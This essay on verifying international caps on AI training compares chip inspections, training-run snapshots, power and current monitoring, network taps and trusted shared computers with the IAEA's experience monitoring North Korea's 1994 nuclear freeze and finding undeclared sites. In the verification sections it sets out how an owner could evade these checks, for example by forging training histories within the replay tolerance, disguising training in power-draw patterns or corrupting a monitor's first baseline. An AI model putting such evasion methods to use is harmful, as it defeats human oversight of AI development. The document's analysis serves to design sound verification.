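In Shavit's version, an inspector first checks that a chip's serial number matches the one requested, which confirms that the owner has not quietly sold it. The inspector then reads the evidence saved on the chip and looks for signs of tampering with the parts that save it. Counting chips needs less access. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work describes inspectors who visit, count the chips and install cameras. Inspectors can learn from the count how much computing the site could have done, but not which computations it ran.

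They don't have to open every chip. Suppose that 1 percent of the declared chips hold evidence of a forbidden run, and inspectors choose 300 at random. Each choice has a 99 percent chance of missing, so

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent

The size of the stock hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for 50,000 chips as for five million if the share is still 1 percent. If the share falls to 0.1 percent, the chance of detection drops to 26 percent, and inspectors need about 3,000 checks to bring it back to 95 percent. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would need 29,000 H100-class chips, which is 2.9 percent of a stock of a million.

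This calculation holds only if the evidence is on the chip, inspectors choose the sample themselves, and the owner has no time to swap chips before inspectors arrive. A determined owner would try to defeat these conditions. The 95 percent figure also applies only to declared chips. If the run took place on chips missing from the list, inspectors would find no evidence of it on any of the 300 they sampled.

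Shavit's formula accounts for chips that happened to save nothing. If each chip saves evidence at random times, once every ten days on average, about 95 percent of chips will have saved something within 30 days. On that basis, he calculated that roughly 60 checks a year among 100,000 chips would give a 90 percent chance of catching a training run that broke a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. However, evidence saved before a run crosses the limit does not show a violation, so this estimate holds only for runs that continue to about twice the limit.

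Shavit estimated that 232,000 checks a year would be needed for ten million somewhat faster chips worldwide and a limit near 10^25. If each inspector checked a thousand chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Pay may make them hard to hire. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

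### Evidence saved on the chip

Shavit proposed using snapshots of the model as evidence. During training, each chip holds a portion of the model's parameters in its memory, and every training step changes them. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would pause the work, copy that portion to storage and calculate a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string of digits computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. The owner keeps the copy, while the hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that inspectors trust. An inspector can later demand the file that produced the hash, and in practice only the original will match.

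A snapshot can expose an undeclared run from a very small sample, just as a swipe from the glove boxes at Yongbyon could expose an undeclared batch of plutonium. The snapshot can also lead inspectors to the size of the run, because the owner has to produce that run's history. The swipes could not lead inspectors to the size of a batch.

A chip's security features are vulnerable because its owner, which may be a government, has the chip in private for years. Baker and colleagues recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. They think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand attack. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors would also have to trust evidence from chips that the inspected country, or an ally, might have designed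 or made.

Shavit also conceded that the built-in software has no straightforward way to tell model training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt until someone finds one. His guarantee therefore covers only the chips that the owner allows inspectors to monitor. North Korea offered similarly limited access in 1993, when it let inspectors maintain some cameras but kept them away from everything else.

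### Repeating part of a declared run

When inspectors find a snapshot, Shavit would require the owner to explain it with a training transcript. This would contain the settings, the random numbers that the run started from, the data in the order the model received it, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. Repeating the entire run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would test only a few pairs of neighbouring copies. For each pair, they would resume training from the earlier copy on the recorded data and see whether they reach the later one.

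Inspectors who repeat a model's training will reproduce the original result only approximately, because tiny differences in hardware and rounding make even honest repetitions differ. They therefore have to accept any result within some tolerance, and a forger can aim for that range. Researchers had already fooled early versions of this test when Shavit wrote. Baker and colleagues describe additional checks against the known forgeries, but these are rules of thumb, and a new kind of forgery might get past them. Repeating a model's answers is easier than repeating its training. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could reproduce the answers exactly with whole-number arithmetic and recorded random numbers.

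One defence is to require the owner to hand over a hash of the settings and the data before the run starts. At that point nobody knows what the parameters will be when a chip takes its snapshot, so nobody can prepare a false history that ends at those parameters. This works when a developer trains on a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training material, so the owner has no complete dataset to hash beforehand, and Shavit saw no obvious solution. This problem was minor in 2023 but has grown as developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning.

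Even if inspectors reproduce a declared run perfectly, they prove only that it happened as declared. To find out whether there was also an undeclared run, they have to determine what the chips were used for the rest of the time.

### Accounting for the rest of the time

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could use to report how much computing each customer received:

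operations = peak speed × share of peak achieved × active seconds × number of chips

Over 100 days, 20,000 H100-class chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed could have performed 6.9 × 10^25 operations. If the owner declares 3 × 10^25 of training, 3.9 × 10^25 are unaccounted for, enough for a second run larger than the first. That capacity may have sat idle, or the owner may have used it to answer customers' questions or train an undeclared model.

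The result depends heavily on the assumed 40 percent. At 30 percent the remainder is 2.2 × 10^25, and at 50 percent it is 5.6 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues report that the real share varies from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the programming. Inefficient software could therefore make an honest owner look guilty, while a dishonest owner with very efficient software could hide a run within the margin.

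Inspectors can test the innocent explanations to some extent. They can check a claim that chips were idle against power use, because idle chips draw less power than busy ones. Answering questions leaves records. For a model with 400 billion parameters, 3.9 × 10^25 operations correspond to about 49 trillion tokens, and an owner who processed that many should be able to give inspectors a random sample to rerun. Inspectors would also want to know who received the answers, because a model produces very similar output during reinforcement learning.

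A power meter outside the owner's control cannot by itself show how much work a data centre has done, because the energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the owner controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this effect on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, and calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss. In the worst case, it could miss 116 percent of everything the machine could do in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41 percent. The figure fell to 5.9 percent when inspectors could also repeat the declared work under known conditions and the owner faced the tightest restrictions.

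If those fractions held for the 20,000 chips, whose full capacity over 100 days is 1.7 × 10^26 operations, a meter alone could miss 7 × 10^25 operations or more, which is larger than the gap it was supposed to explain. With the tightest restrictions, it could miss about 1 × 10^25, which is at least small enough to rule out a second run as large as the declared one.

Power meters are better at detecting training than at measuring it. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a detector caught at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise the team found hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the detector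 still caught 87 percent of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training with that disguise also took 93 to 267 percent more computing. Other work with a similar rhythm also sets off the detector, and the team had no measurements from a real facility to test it on.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) put a sensor much closer to the chip. He first recorded permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. This caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a typical delay of three seconds. But if the owner secretly trains a model during the first recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training. A false first recording, like a false initial declaration, gives inspectors the wrong baseline for everything they measure afterwards.

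A blunter approach is to make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips running a model can work in small groups. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and very slow ones to everything else. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits hindered training models but not running them, and points to a prototype by the engineering firm Amodo. Inspectors would have to guard the cables but would not need to read anyone's code.

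### Records that the owner cannot rewrite

North Korea's operators could falsify their records, but they could not change the isotopes in their waste to match. There is no comparable physical evidence to check a computer log against. An owner can write a false log as easily as a true one, with any date on it, and a deleted file leaves nothing to sample once new data has overwritten it. At the Radiochemical Laboratory, traces in the walls and pipes partly made up for a break in the camera record. Inspectors shut out of a data centre for a year would find no similar traces when they returned.

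So some form of the evidence has to leave the owner's control while the work is happening. In Cankaya's design, small devices on the cables between each group of servers and the outside world copy the traffic, calculate hashes of it and send only the hashes to inspectors. The owner stores the traffic itself. Inspectors later choose hashes at random and demand the matching data, and the owner fails the check if it cannot produce them. The owner can still delete data, but the inspectors' hashes would show that the data had existed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes such a device for the link between a data centre and the internet.

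These taps work better for checking model use than training. When a model is in use, questions and answers cross the boundary as text, but most training traffic stays inside the cluster, in volumes that are hard to copy. To check training, inspectors would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap a random sample of its internal links. Cankaya lists such sampling among the questions engineers have not yet settled.

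From the day an agreement took effect, inspectors would need a list of chips by serial number, meters and taps under guard, and hashes of every large model that already existed. Before each new run started, they would need hashes of its settings and data. The owner would have to keep the matching files, along with the software and random numbers needed to repeat the work. Nobody could reconstruct these records later, just as the IAEA could not recover the positions of the fuel rods after the 1994 refuelling.

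For training before that day, inspectors would have only the records developers had kept for their own purposes, with no outside hash to show when they were written. Inspectors could repeat parts of an old run if the files survived, but they could not rule out that the owner had invented the history or left out another run. It may be more sensible to register existing models and start the accounts from there. The Agreed Framework also set the past aside, though for diplomatic reasons, while an AI agreement might have to do so because there is no technical way to verify it.

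Proposals differ on how long owners should keep the files. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing customers' prompts would add around 0.01 percent or less to the cost of processing them, but they suggest that a few days might be enough where nothing looks wrong, because stored prompts can leak. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to recheck old records with better software, since a forger cannot know what future software will detect. Keeping the files longer seems wiser when a state is noncooperative. The IAEA had no reason to ask about North Korea's activities in 1989 until 1992, and by then a file kept for a few days would have been gone.

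### Secrets worth stealing

A government may have better reasons to keep inspectors out of a data centre than North Korea had at Yongbyon. An inspector who measures isotopes in a dust sample cannot take the reactor away, but anyone who copies a model's parameters has the product of the whole training run. The same data centre may also hold patients' medical records or classified intelligence.

The usual proposal is managed access, with computers doing most of the checking. Shavit proposed a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust. The owner loads the real files, which must match hashes handed over earlier. The inspectors' tests then run on those files, and only the results leave the cluster. Lawfare has presented such techniques as a way for the United States and China to check each other without revealing their data. Harack and colleagues propose building an entire data centre that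 both sides have verified.

For the remaining human visits, Baker and colleagues borrow from nuclear practice. The owner's staff would escort inspectors everywhere, and inspectors would read their instruments on site under supervision. The owner could take apart a random sample of the instruments to look for hidden functions. Customers with sensitive data could keep their own records and produce them on request.

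Both sides still have to trust a shared computer. According to Cankaya, arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. He proposes that each side bring its own computer instead. At least three computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, would receive the same files in a sealed room and repeat the same work. A result would leave the room only if the computers' outputs matched. Simple glass splitters, which both sides can examine under a microscope, would give each side a copy of every signal going in or out.

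This replaces trust in electronics with trust in guards, locks and cables, which arms inspectors understand much better. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10 percent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. He published the draft partly so that specialists could point out its flaws. The draft leaves open who would investigate a discrepancy between the machines.

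Military work is the hardest kind of secret for inspections to accommodate. North Korea kept inspectors out of two sites by calling them military. A data centre's owner could keep inspectors away from some racks just by labelling those racks classified. Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty might have to cover even very sensitive uses, and recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

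A cruder compromise would exempt a fixed number of chips from everything except counting. A tenth of the chips take ten times as long to reach a computing threshold, so the size of the exemption would matter more than the reason for it. Negotiators could therefore agree on a number without learning what the chips were for, but they would have to lower it as developers found ways to do more with less computing.

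### Faults, refusals and partial access

If a repeated calculation does not match its hash, the owner may have cheated, a memory chip may have failed, or the inspectors' software may have a bug. Cankaya worries that a cheat could pass off anomalies as malfunctions, and that inspectors who treated every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. Inspectors had the same difficulty in North Korea, because some of its explanations for its isotopes were plausible. Cankaya expects millions of checks a day, so a data centre would produce many more such cases. But engineers could test the system beforehand to find out how often the equipment fails when nobody is cheating.

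If a result is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors ask for clarification, then investigate the machines or staff concerned, then use more intrusive methods on that part of the site. After that, inspectors could demand a temporary pause of the cluster or impose partial penalties. A pause would be especially useful because switched-off chips cannot continue a forbidden run or overwrite stored data. But the owner has to agree to it, and North Korea ignored a similar request during the 1994 refuelling.

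An owner might also copy North Korea's "continuity of safeguards", letting inspectors maintain the taps and meters but refusing to answer questions about what they had recorded. This would do less damage than it did at Yongbyon if the owner kept the underlying files, because inspectors could keep collecting hashes and ask their questions a year later. If the owner deleted the files or cut the taps, inspectors would be in the same position as the IAEA in February 1993, able to report a refusal but not to prove the reason for it. They would still know which machines and which days the owner would not explain. That evidence would be harder to dismiss than a rival's satellite photographs, because it would come from instruments the owner had examined and accepted.

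## Why did the monitored freeze of 1994 collapse in 2002?

Under the Agreed Framework, IAEA inspectors had to confirm that five facilities stayed shut, which they could do for eight years. This was a smaller job than finding out what had happened in 1989, which North Korea had stopped them from finishing and the framework no longer required. The arrangement then collapsed in under three months over a uranium programme that the inspectors had no right to look for.

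### What each side promised

Robert Gallucci, for the United States, and Kang Sok Ju, for North Korea, signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. The four-page text, printed in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), committed North Korea to freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and "related facilities" within a month, under IAEA monitoring, and eventually to dismantle them. In practice, the freeze covered the five main facilities in North Korea's 1992 declaration, including two unfinished reactors, a 50-megawatt one at Yongbyon and a 200-megawatt one at Taechon.

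In return, the United States agreed to arrange for two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003. These are a common type of power reactor, cooled by ordinary water, and US officials thought them harder to misuse for weapons. Until the first one was ready, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the energy it was giving up. The oil was generous compensation, since the only working reactor was tiny and, as Pollack (2003) notes in *The United States, North Korea, and the End*, Yongbyon had no power grid for it to feed.

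Both governments also promised to lower trade barriers within three months, open liaison offices and eventually exchange ambassadors. The United States would give formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons. North Korea would stay in the NPT and "consistently take steps" to implement a 1992 declaration by the two Koreas. In that declaration they had renounced nuclear weapons, reprocessing plants and enrichment plants, but the Agreed Framework itself does not mention enrichment.

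### The postponed inspections

Another clause postponed the dispute over North Korea's 1992 declaration to the IAEA. North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until "a significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, though it had to do so before key nuclear components arrived. Full compliance included taking every step the IAEA considered necessary to check that the declaration was correct and complete. A supply contract signed in December 1995 defined the "significant portion" as the main buildings for the first reactor, without the reactor's major systems inside. North Korea could therefore keep inspectors out of the two suspected waste sites until those buildings were finished.

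According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, US officials said that North Korea would not accept earlier inspections and that the delay carried little risk. If North Korea backed out early, it would have gained some oil and help storing its spent fuel. If it refused the inspections later, it would be left with the "empty shells" of two reactors. North Korea saw the delay as a way to hold the United States to its promises. Critics objected that North Korea had broken a treaty and was getting easier terms than countries that had kept it.

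The clause also made the timetable very tight. The agency later estimated that verification would take three to four years, and it had to end before the key components arrived. If North Korea delayed verification until the buildings were finished, as the text allowed, construction might stall for years while inspectors worked. In 1994 US officials expected verification to begin in about 1999, which left almost no slack before 2003.

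### What inspectors could see

IAEA inspectors confirmed the freeze in late November 1994 and kept a continuous presence in the country. They relied mainly on seals, along with cameras and inspections at 20 minutes' to an hour's notice. A few times a year they photographed the unfinished reactors and compared the pictures with earlier ones. GAO reported that the IAEA was confident that operations and construction at all five facilities had stopped. Meanwhile, an American contractor packed the roughly 8,000 spent fuel rods from the small reactor into steel canisters, finishing in April 2000.

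North Korea let inspectors check that the rods had been in a reactor but not measure how much plutonium they held. It refused swipe samples and visits to some support buildings. It also refused instruments for the liquid waste tanks, which held evidence about past reprocessing. A change in level or density would have shown that someone was removing or diluting the waste. Seals could not rule this out, because the tanks fed into pipes that inspectors could not reach.

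North Korea argued that the tanks and the rods belonged to the postponed investigation of its past. The text of the Agreed Framework gives this some support. The United States said that "full cooperation" with the freeze must include preserving evidence, but GAO found nothing about preservation in the Framework or the agreements that followed it. The United States had not always backed the agency either. *US-DPRK Agreed Framework*, a chronology by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, records that in 1995 Washington rejected as "not implementable" the agency's request to examine the rods before they were packed.

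Inspectors also lacked a full account of parts for the unfinished reactors. North Korea said it had made only half of the graphite blocks for the 50-megawatt reactor and none for the larger one. But a former US defence secretary had testified that the two reactors were due for completion in 1995 and 1996, in which case most of the blocks should have existed.

North Korea also kept its reprocessing plant ready for use. For a short time each month, operators ran the machines that separate plutonium while inspectors watched. The operators explained that the machines had to work in case the Agreed Framework collapsed.

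From March 1996, inspectors also visited some lesser facilities outside the freeze. But when US intelligence suspected in 1998 that North Korea had an underground nuclear site at Kumchang-ri, the United States had to negotiate its own visit. The visiting team found no reactor or reprocessing plant.

### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

Pollack reports that the two larger reactors were expected to produce about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year. At about 6 kilograms a weapon, that is enough for more than forty weapons a year. Thomas Hubbard, a former US ambassador to South Korea, concluded that without the agreement North Korea could have had as many as 100 weapons by 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

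These figures assume that North Korea would have finished the reactors and kept them running through the economic collapse and famine of the 1990s. If North Korea was telling the truth about the graphite blocks, it was also further from finishing the reactors than Washington believed.

A more cautious estimate leaves them out. The rods unloaded from the small reactor in 1994 held about 25 kilograms of plutonium, which had built up over five to eight years at 3 to 5 kilograms a year. At that rate, the reactor would have made another 25 to 40 kilograms over eight years of steady running. The freeze therefore kept North Korea from obtaining roughly 50 to 65 kilograms, including the plutonium in the rods, which is enough for eight to ten weapons. Even by this estimate, while the agreement lasted it achieved a lot for one with so little inspection.

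### Late reactors and late oil

In March 1995, the United States, Japan and South Korea founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to build the reactors and buy the oil. The United States led it, but South Korea and Japan were to pay for most of the reactors. Bill Clinton had promised in a letter to use "the full powers of my office" to get the reactors built, subject to the approval of Congress. Weeks after the letter, the Republicans won control of Congress, and many of them disliked the deal.

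North Korea caused some of the delay. It objected at first to South Korean reactors, and in August 1998 it fired a missile over Japan, which made the project harder to defend for every government funding it. Site work began in 1997, but KEDO did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. By then nobody expected a working reactor before 2008.

The oil deliveries went better. According to a second GAO audit, *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), North Korea had received 1.9 million tons by July 1999, at a cost of $222 million. Officials had based the annual quota on what one power station could burn at full capacity, which was about 45 percent of the country's heavy fuel oil needs in 1996. But KEDO had to raise the money from its members each year, and deliveries were irregular. Some months it sent nothing, and in October 1996 it sent a fifth of the year's supply to ports with little storage.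 It did not complete the 1997 quota until January 1998, or the 1998 quota until February 1999. State Department officials thought North Korea had put perhaps 5 percent of the oil to unauthorised uses.

North Korea used the freeze to press for late oil deliveries. In *Senate Hearing 105-652*, held in 1998, a senator complained that KEDO was $47 million in debt and that North Korea had responded to the late oil by starting maintenance at its reprocessing plant. North Korea also stopped packing the fuel rods that April and did not agree to resume until September.

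By October 2002, both governments could point to promises that the other had not kept, although several of North Korea's were not yet due.

| Promise | When due | Position in October 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze of five facilities | Within one month | In place for almost eight years |
| Fuel oil | 500,000 tons a year | Still arriving, after repeated delays |
| Two light-water reactors | Target date of 2003 | First concrete just poured |
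| Lower trade barriers | Within three months | Partly done, mainly in 2000 |
| Liaison offices | No date | None open, partly because North Korea resisted |
| Full compliance with safeguards | When the first reactor's main buildings were complete | Not yet due |
| Removal of spent fuel from the country | When key reactor components began to arrive | Not yet due; rods in canisters at Yongbyon |

Relations had also worsened. George W. Bush, who took office in January 2001, thought Clinton had been too soft, and a year later he called North Korea part of an "axis of evil". The United States wanted inspections to start early so that they would not delay the reactors, but North Korea hesitated to reveal its secrets in exchange for reactors it no longer expected to receive.

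### The accusation and the end of the oil

In the summer of 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea was buying equipment for a uranium enrichment plant. James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, raised this conclusion in Pyongyang in early October but, by his own account, presented no specific evidence. He said that North Korea had to dismantle the programme before relations could improve.

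A deputy foreign minister angrily denied that the programme existed. North Korea's leaders met through the night, and the next day Kang Sok Ju, who had signed the Agreed Framework, gave a different answer. Kelly said Kang made it "quite clear" that the programme was going ahead. North Korean officials later told an American journalist that Kang had said only that the country was "entitled to have nuclear weapons". The Americans debated what Kang meant before deciding that he had admitted to the programme.

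On 16 October, the State Department announced that North Korea had acknowledged the programme (Boucher, 2002, *North Korea Nuclear Program Violates Treaty Commitments*). Nine days later North Korea offered to address American concerns in return for a non-aggression treaty, recognition of its sovereignty and no interference with its economy. The Bush administration refused to negotiate because it thought talks would reward a violation.

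On 14 November 2002, the board of the KEDO consortium, which by then included the European Union, suspended oil deliveries to North Korea from December. KEDO (2002) made future shipments depend on "concrete and credible actions" by North Korea to dismantle its uranium programme. The board let through one last tanker, already at sea with 47,000 tons of oil, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Agree With U.S., Suspend Oil for N. Korea* (2002).

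### Ten days in December

North Korea announced on 12 December that it would restart its reactors to make up for the lost energy, and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, replied that they had to stay because the 1992 safeguards agreement still applied even if the freeze was over. He proposed a meeting of experts to arrange the change from the freeze to safeguards under that agreement. North Korea answered that it had agreed the freeze with the United States, so the matter did not concern the agency. It had taken roughly this position since 1994, and inspectors could work around the disagreement only while North Korea wanted them there.

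The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes how the monitoring ended. On 21 December 2002, North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the small reactor and disabled the surveillance equipment. They did the same at the spent fuel pond the next day. They reached the fuel plant on the 23rd and had finished with the reprocessing plant by the 24th. On the 27th North Korea told the inspectors to leave, and the last two were due to fly out on the 31st. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003.

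The monitoring worked very well as an alarm. Inspectors at the site reported the first broken seals the same day. But nobody had agreed on a response, and the United States, which was preparing for war in Iraq, had already stopped the oil shipments and refused to negotiate.

### Cheating, or a limit thrown away?

Bush said in March 2003, "The United States honored its side of the agreement. North Korea didn't." Gallucci, who had negotiated for Clinton, agreed at least that there were grounds to suspect North Korea. In a reply quoted in the blog post *Yes, Selig Harrison, North Korea Cheated*, he and his co-author wrote that the United States had for years held "well-founded suspicions" about enrichment.

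North Korean officials described their enrichment work as a response to Bush's hostility. In *North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Efforts Shrouded in Mystery*, Kerr collected the dates that US officials and agencies had given for the start of the programme. They range from 1994 to about 2000, and most fall between 1997 and 1999. If any of them is right, the programme began before Bush took office, though it could still have been a response to the delays under Clinton or a hedge against the deal failing.

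North Korea had a technical defence. Pollack points out that it had no operating enrichment plant to declare, that it did not yet have to open undeclared sites, and that light-water reactors run on enriched uranium. These points are a weak defence of a secret programme. If the programme was meant for weapons, it broke both the NPT and the promise to implement the 1992 declaration with South Korea, however far it had got. *What I Found in North Korea* describes the strongest later evidence, a hall of 2,000 centrifuges that North Korea showed a visiting American group in 2010. The hall makes it very hard to argue that Washington had invented the whole programme, but it does not show how far the work had got by 2002.

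Critics of the Bush administration concentrate on what it gave up. The Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point* says that in October 2002 North Korea had no nuclear weapons, very little separated plutonium and only a fledgling centrifuge programme. The claim about weapons is an estimate, because the CIA had judged since 1993 that North Korea had produced enough plutonium for one or two. It is more certain that plutonium was a quicker route to weapons than centrifuges, since the rods at Yongbyon held enough plutonium for about four weapons and there was a working plant nearby to extract it.

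The uranium route was much slower. Richard Garwin, an American weapons physicist whom Pollack cites, calculated that 1,300 good centrifuges would need about three years to enrich the 60 kilograms required for a simple uranium bomb. According to one report, North Korea's centrifuges might have been a third as productive, in which case 1,300 of them would need nine years. A more advanced bomb design would roughly halve these times. The CIA said in November 2002 that the plant was at least three years from operating.

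US officials later became less sure even of that. Arms Control Wonk's *The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program* (2007) discusses testimony in which two officials conceded that the intelligence on enrichment was sketchy. In *Did North Korea Cheat?* (2005), Harrison had already accused the administration of distorting it. Some officials had also welcomed the intelligence. John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control in 2002, later called it "the hammer I had been looking for" to destroy the agreement.

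The dispute over uranium ended the limit on plutonium. Hecker and Serbin (2021) estimate in *North Korea Hinge Points* that North Korea had no nuclear weapons in 2000, enough material for four to six in 2008, and enough for about 45 in 2020, though with large uncertainties. The oil that had helped keep the seals in place cost $49 million to $67 million a year from 1996 to 1998.

Washington could have continued the oil shipments while it demanded answers about uranium. Hayes, in *Tactically Smart, Strategically Stupid*, suggested that North Korea freeze its enrichment work and invite inspectors to check, pending new talks. It is impossible to know whether North Korea would have agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Dilemma* carried the opposing argument that North Korea was never going to allow the postponed inspections, which it says were due by May 2002. That date came from a construction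 schedule, but the 1994 text tied the inspections to finished buildings, and in May 2002 no concrete had been poured. Still, the agreement might well have broken down once the buildings were finished. The evidence supports Bush's claim that North Korea was cheating by pursuing a second route to a bomb. It also supports his critics' objections to the US response, because the second route was years from producing a bomb, and the United States reacted by giving up its hold on material that could be made into several bombs within months.

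An agreement that capped AI training at a list of declared data centres would have the same gap as the freeze. Inspectors could confirm that every listed site was within its limit while the state trained a model in an unlisted building or on chips rented abroad. A cap on one technical method would be no safer, since a developer could stay under a limit on initial training and do the remaining training by reinforcement learning. Negotiators would do better to apply the limit to the whole country and to any method of reaching the forbidden result, and to give inspectors some way to investigate suspected sites or methods that are not on the list. They should also agree beforehand that existing limits and payments continue while the parties investigate a suspected second route, so that an accusation about that route does not automatically end the limits on the first.

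## How were North Korea's undeclared facilities found?

Outsiders have learned about North Korea's undeclared facilities from satellite photographs, customs records, laboratory samples and, increasingly, North Korea's own newspapers. Most of the discoveries came late, and one suspicion was mistaken. In 1999, after months of negotiation, an American team entered a suspected nuclear site and found empty tunnels.

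The delays below rest on public evidence. Governments with their own satellites may have known about some sites years earlier.

| Site | First evidence | What settled the question | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste stores at Yongbyon | Samples and US satellite photographs, 1992 | Nothing, because North Korea refused access | Still open |
| Kumchang-ri tunnels | Satellite photographs of digging, 1989 | American visit, May 1999 | Ten years, for a false alarm |
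| First enrichment hall at Yongbyon | North Korean announcement, 2009 | Tour for American visitors, November 2010 | 19 months after work began, by North Korea's account |
| Kangson enrichment plant | Satellite photographs, public since 2018 | State media photographs, September 2024 | 21 years after completion |
| Second enrichment plant at Yongbyon | Satellite photographs, 2025 | State media photographs, June 2026 | 18 months after work began |

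### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Kumchang-ri lies about 40 kilometres northwest of Yongbyon. According to *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* (an alternative spelling), a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), satellite photographs showed tunnels and pipelines under construction there in 1989. Suspicion grew when analysts worked out that the military crew digging there had also built Yongbyon. The amount of excavated soil suggested a space big enough for a reactor or a reprocessing plant, and the dams and pipes could have been part of a cooling system. But these features would also have suited an underground factory or army base, of which North Korea has many.

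North Korea denied that the site was nuclear, calling it a food store at one point and a national security facility at another. On 16 March 1999, after four rounds of talks, it agreed to a visit. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the State Department's account of the visit. Fourteen Americans travelled to North Korea in May and, after an orientation tour, spent two days underground. They chose their own route and pace, and measured and filmed every underground area. The digging was almost finished, but nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock, and the team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment.

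Sceptics suspected that North Korea had cleared the site first, pointing to satellite images of extra vehicles and people there before the visit (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*). The bare rock in the tunnels makes this unlikely. A crew can truck machinery away in a few weeks, but it would struggle to strip out floors, wiring and pipes without leaving traces.

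A second American visit in May 2000 confirmed the result. Critics replied that North Korea could still convert the tunnels later, which no single visit could rule out. Nobody outside the country has established what the tunnels were for. NTI reports a defector's claim that they vented fumes from an underground uranium mill, but the mill was supposedly 30 kilometres away, and South Korea learned of the claim through a Chinese record of his questioning.

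### What North Korea got for the visit

North Korea reportedly began by asking for $300 million in return for access. American officials refused to pay and said that food aid depended only on humanitarian need. Nevertheless, the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* describes an exchange in the two governments' joint statement. North Korea would provide "satisfactory access", and the United States would take a step to improve relations through a pilot project to help North Korea grow more potatoes. American charities would run the project, along with a food-for-work programme supplied by the UN World Food Programme.

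The link to the much larger food shipments is less certain. Press reports described a confidential document promising 500,000 tons in return for the inspections. The United States announced 100,000 tons six days after the deal and another 400,000 on 17 May, the day before its team set out. Together, these equal the rumoured figure. But the United States was responding both times to World Food Programme appeals during a famine, and it had already given 500,000 tons in 1998. The total for 1999 was 600,000 tons.

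NTI says more definitely that North Korea accepted food instead of cash, and values the 600,000 tons at about $300 million. Its source for the bargain is a South Korean newspaper report from December 1998, eleven weeks before the two sides reached a deal. The potato project was openly part of the deal for access. The food may well have been too, and the timing casts doubt on the official denial, but the public record does not prove that it was.

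### Centrifuges without an address

The first evidence of uranium enrichment came from the equipment North Korea acquired abroad. *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK* (Lair and Lewis, 2025) describes a trade in the 1990s between North Korea and A.Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Khan supplied P2 centrifuges, a Pakistani copy of the European G2, in exchange for Nodong missiles. Customs data on parts that North Korea imported in the early 2000s fit the same design.

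Purchases can show what kind of machine a country is building and, if the orders are large, roughly how many it wants, but not where it will put them. When the United States accused North Korea in October 2002, it did not publicly name a plant. The IAEA wrote to North Korea twice that month asking for an explanation and received no reply. A satellite image from the same year shows a large building under construction at Kangson, on the edge of the capital.

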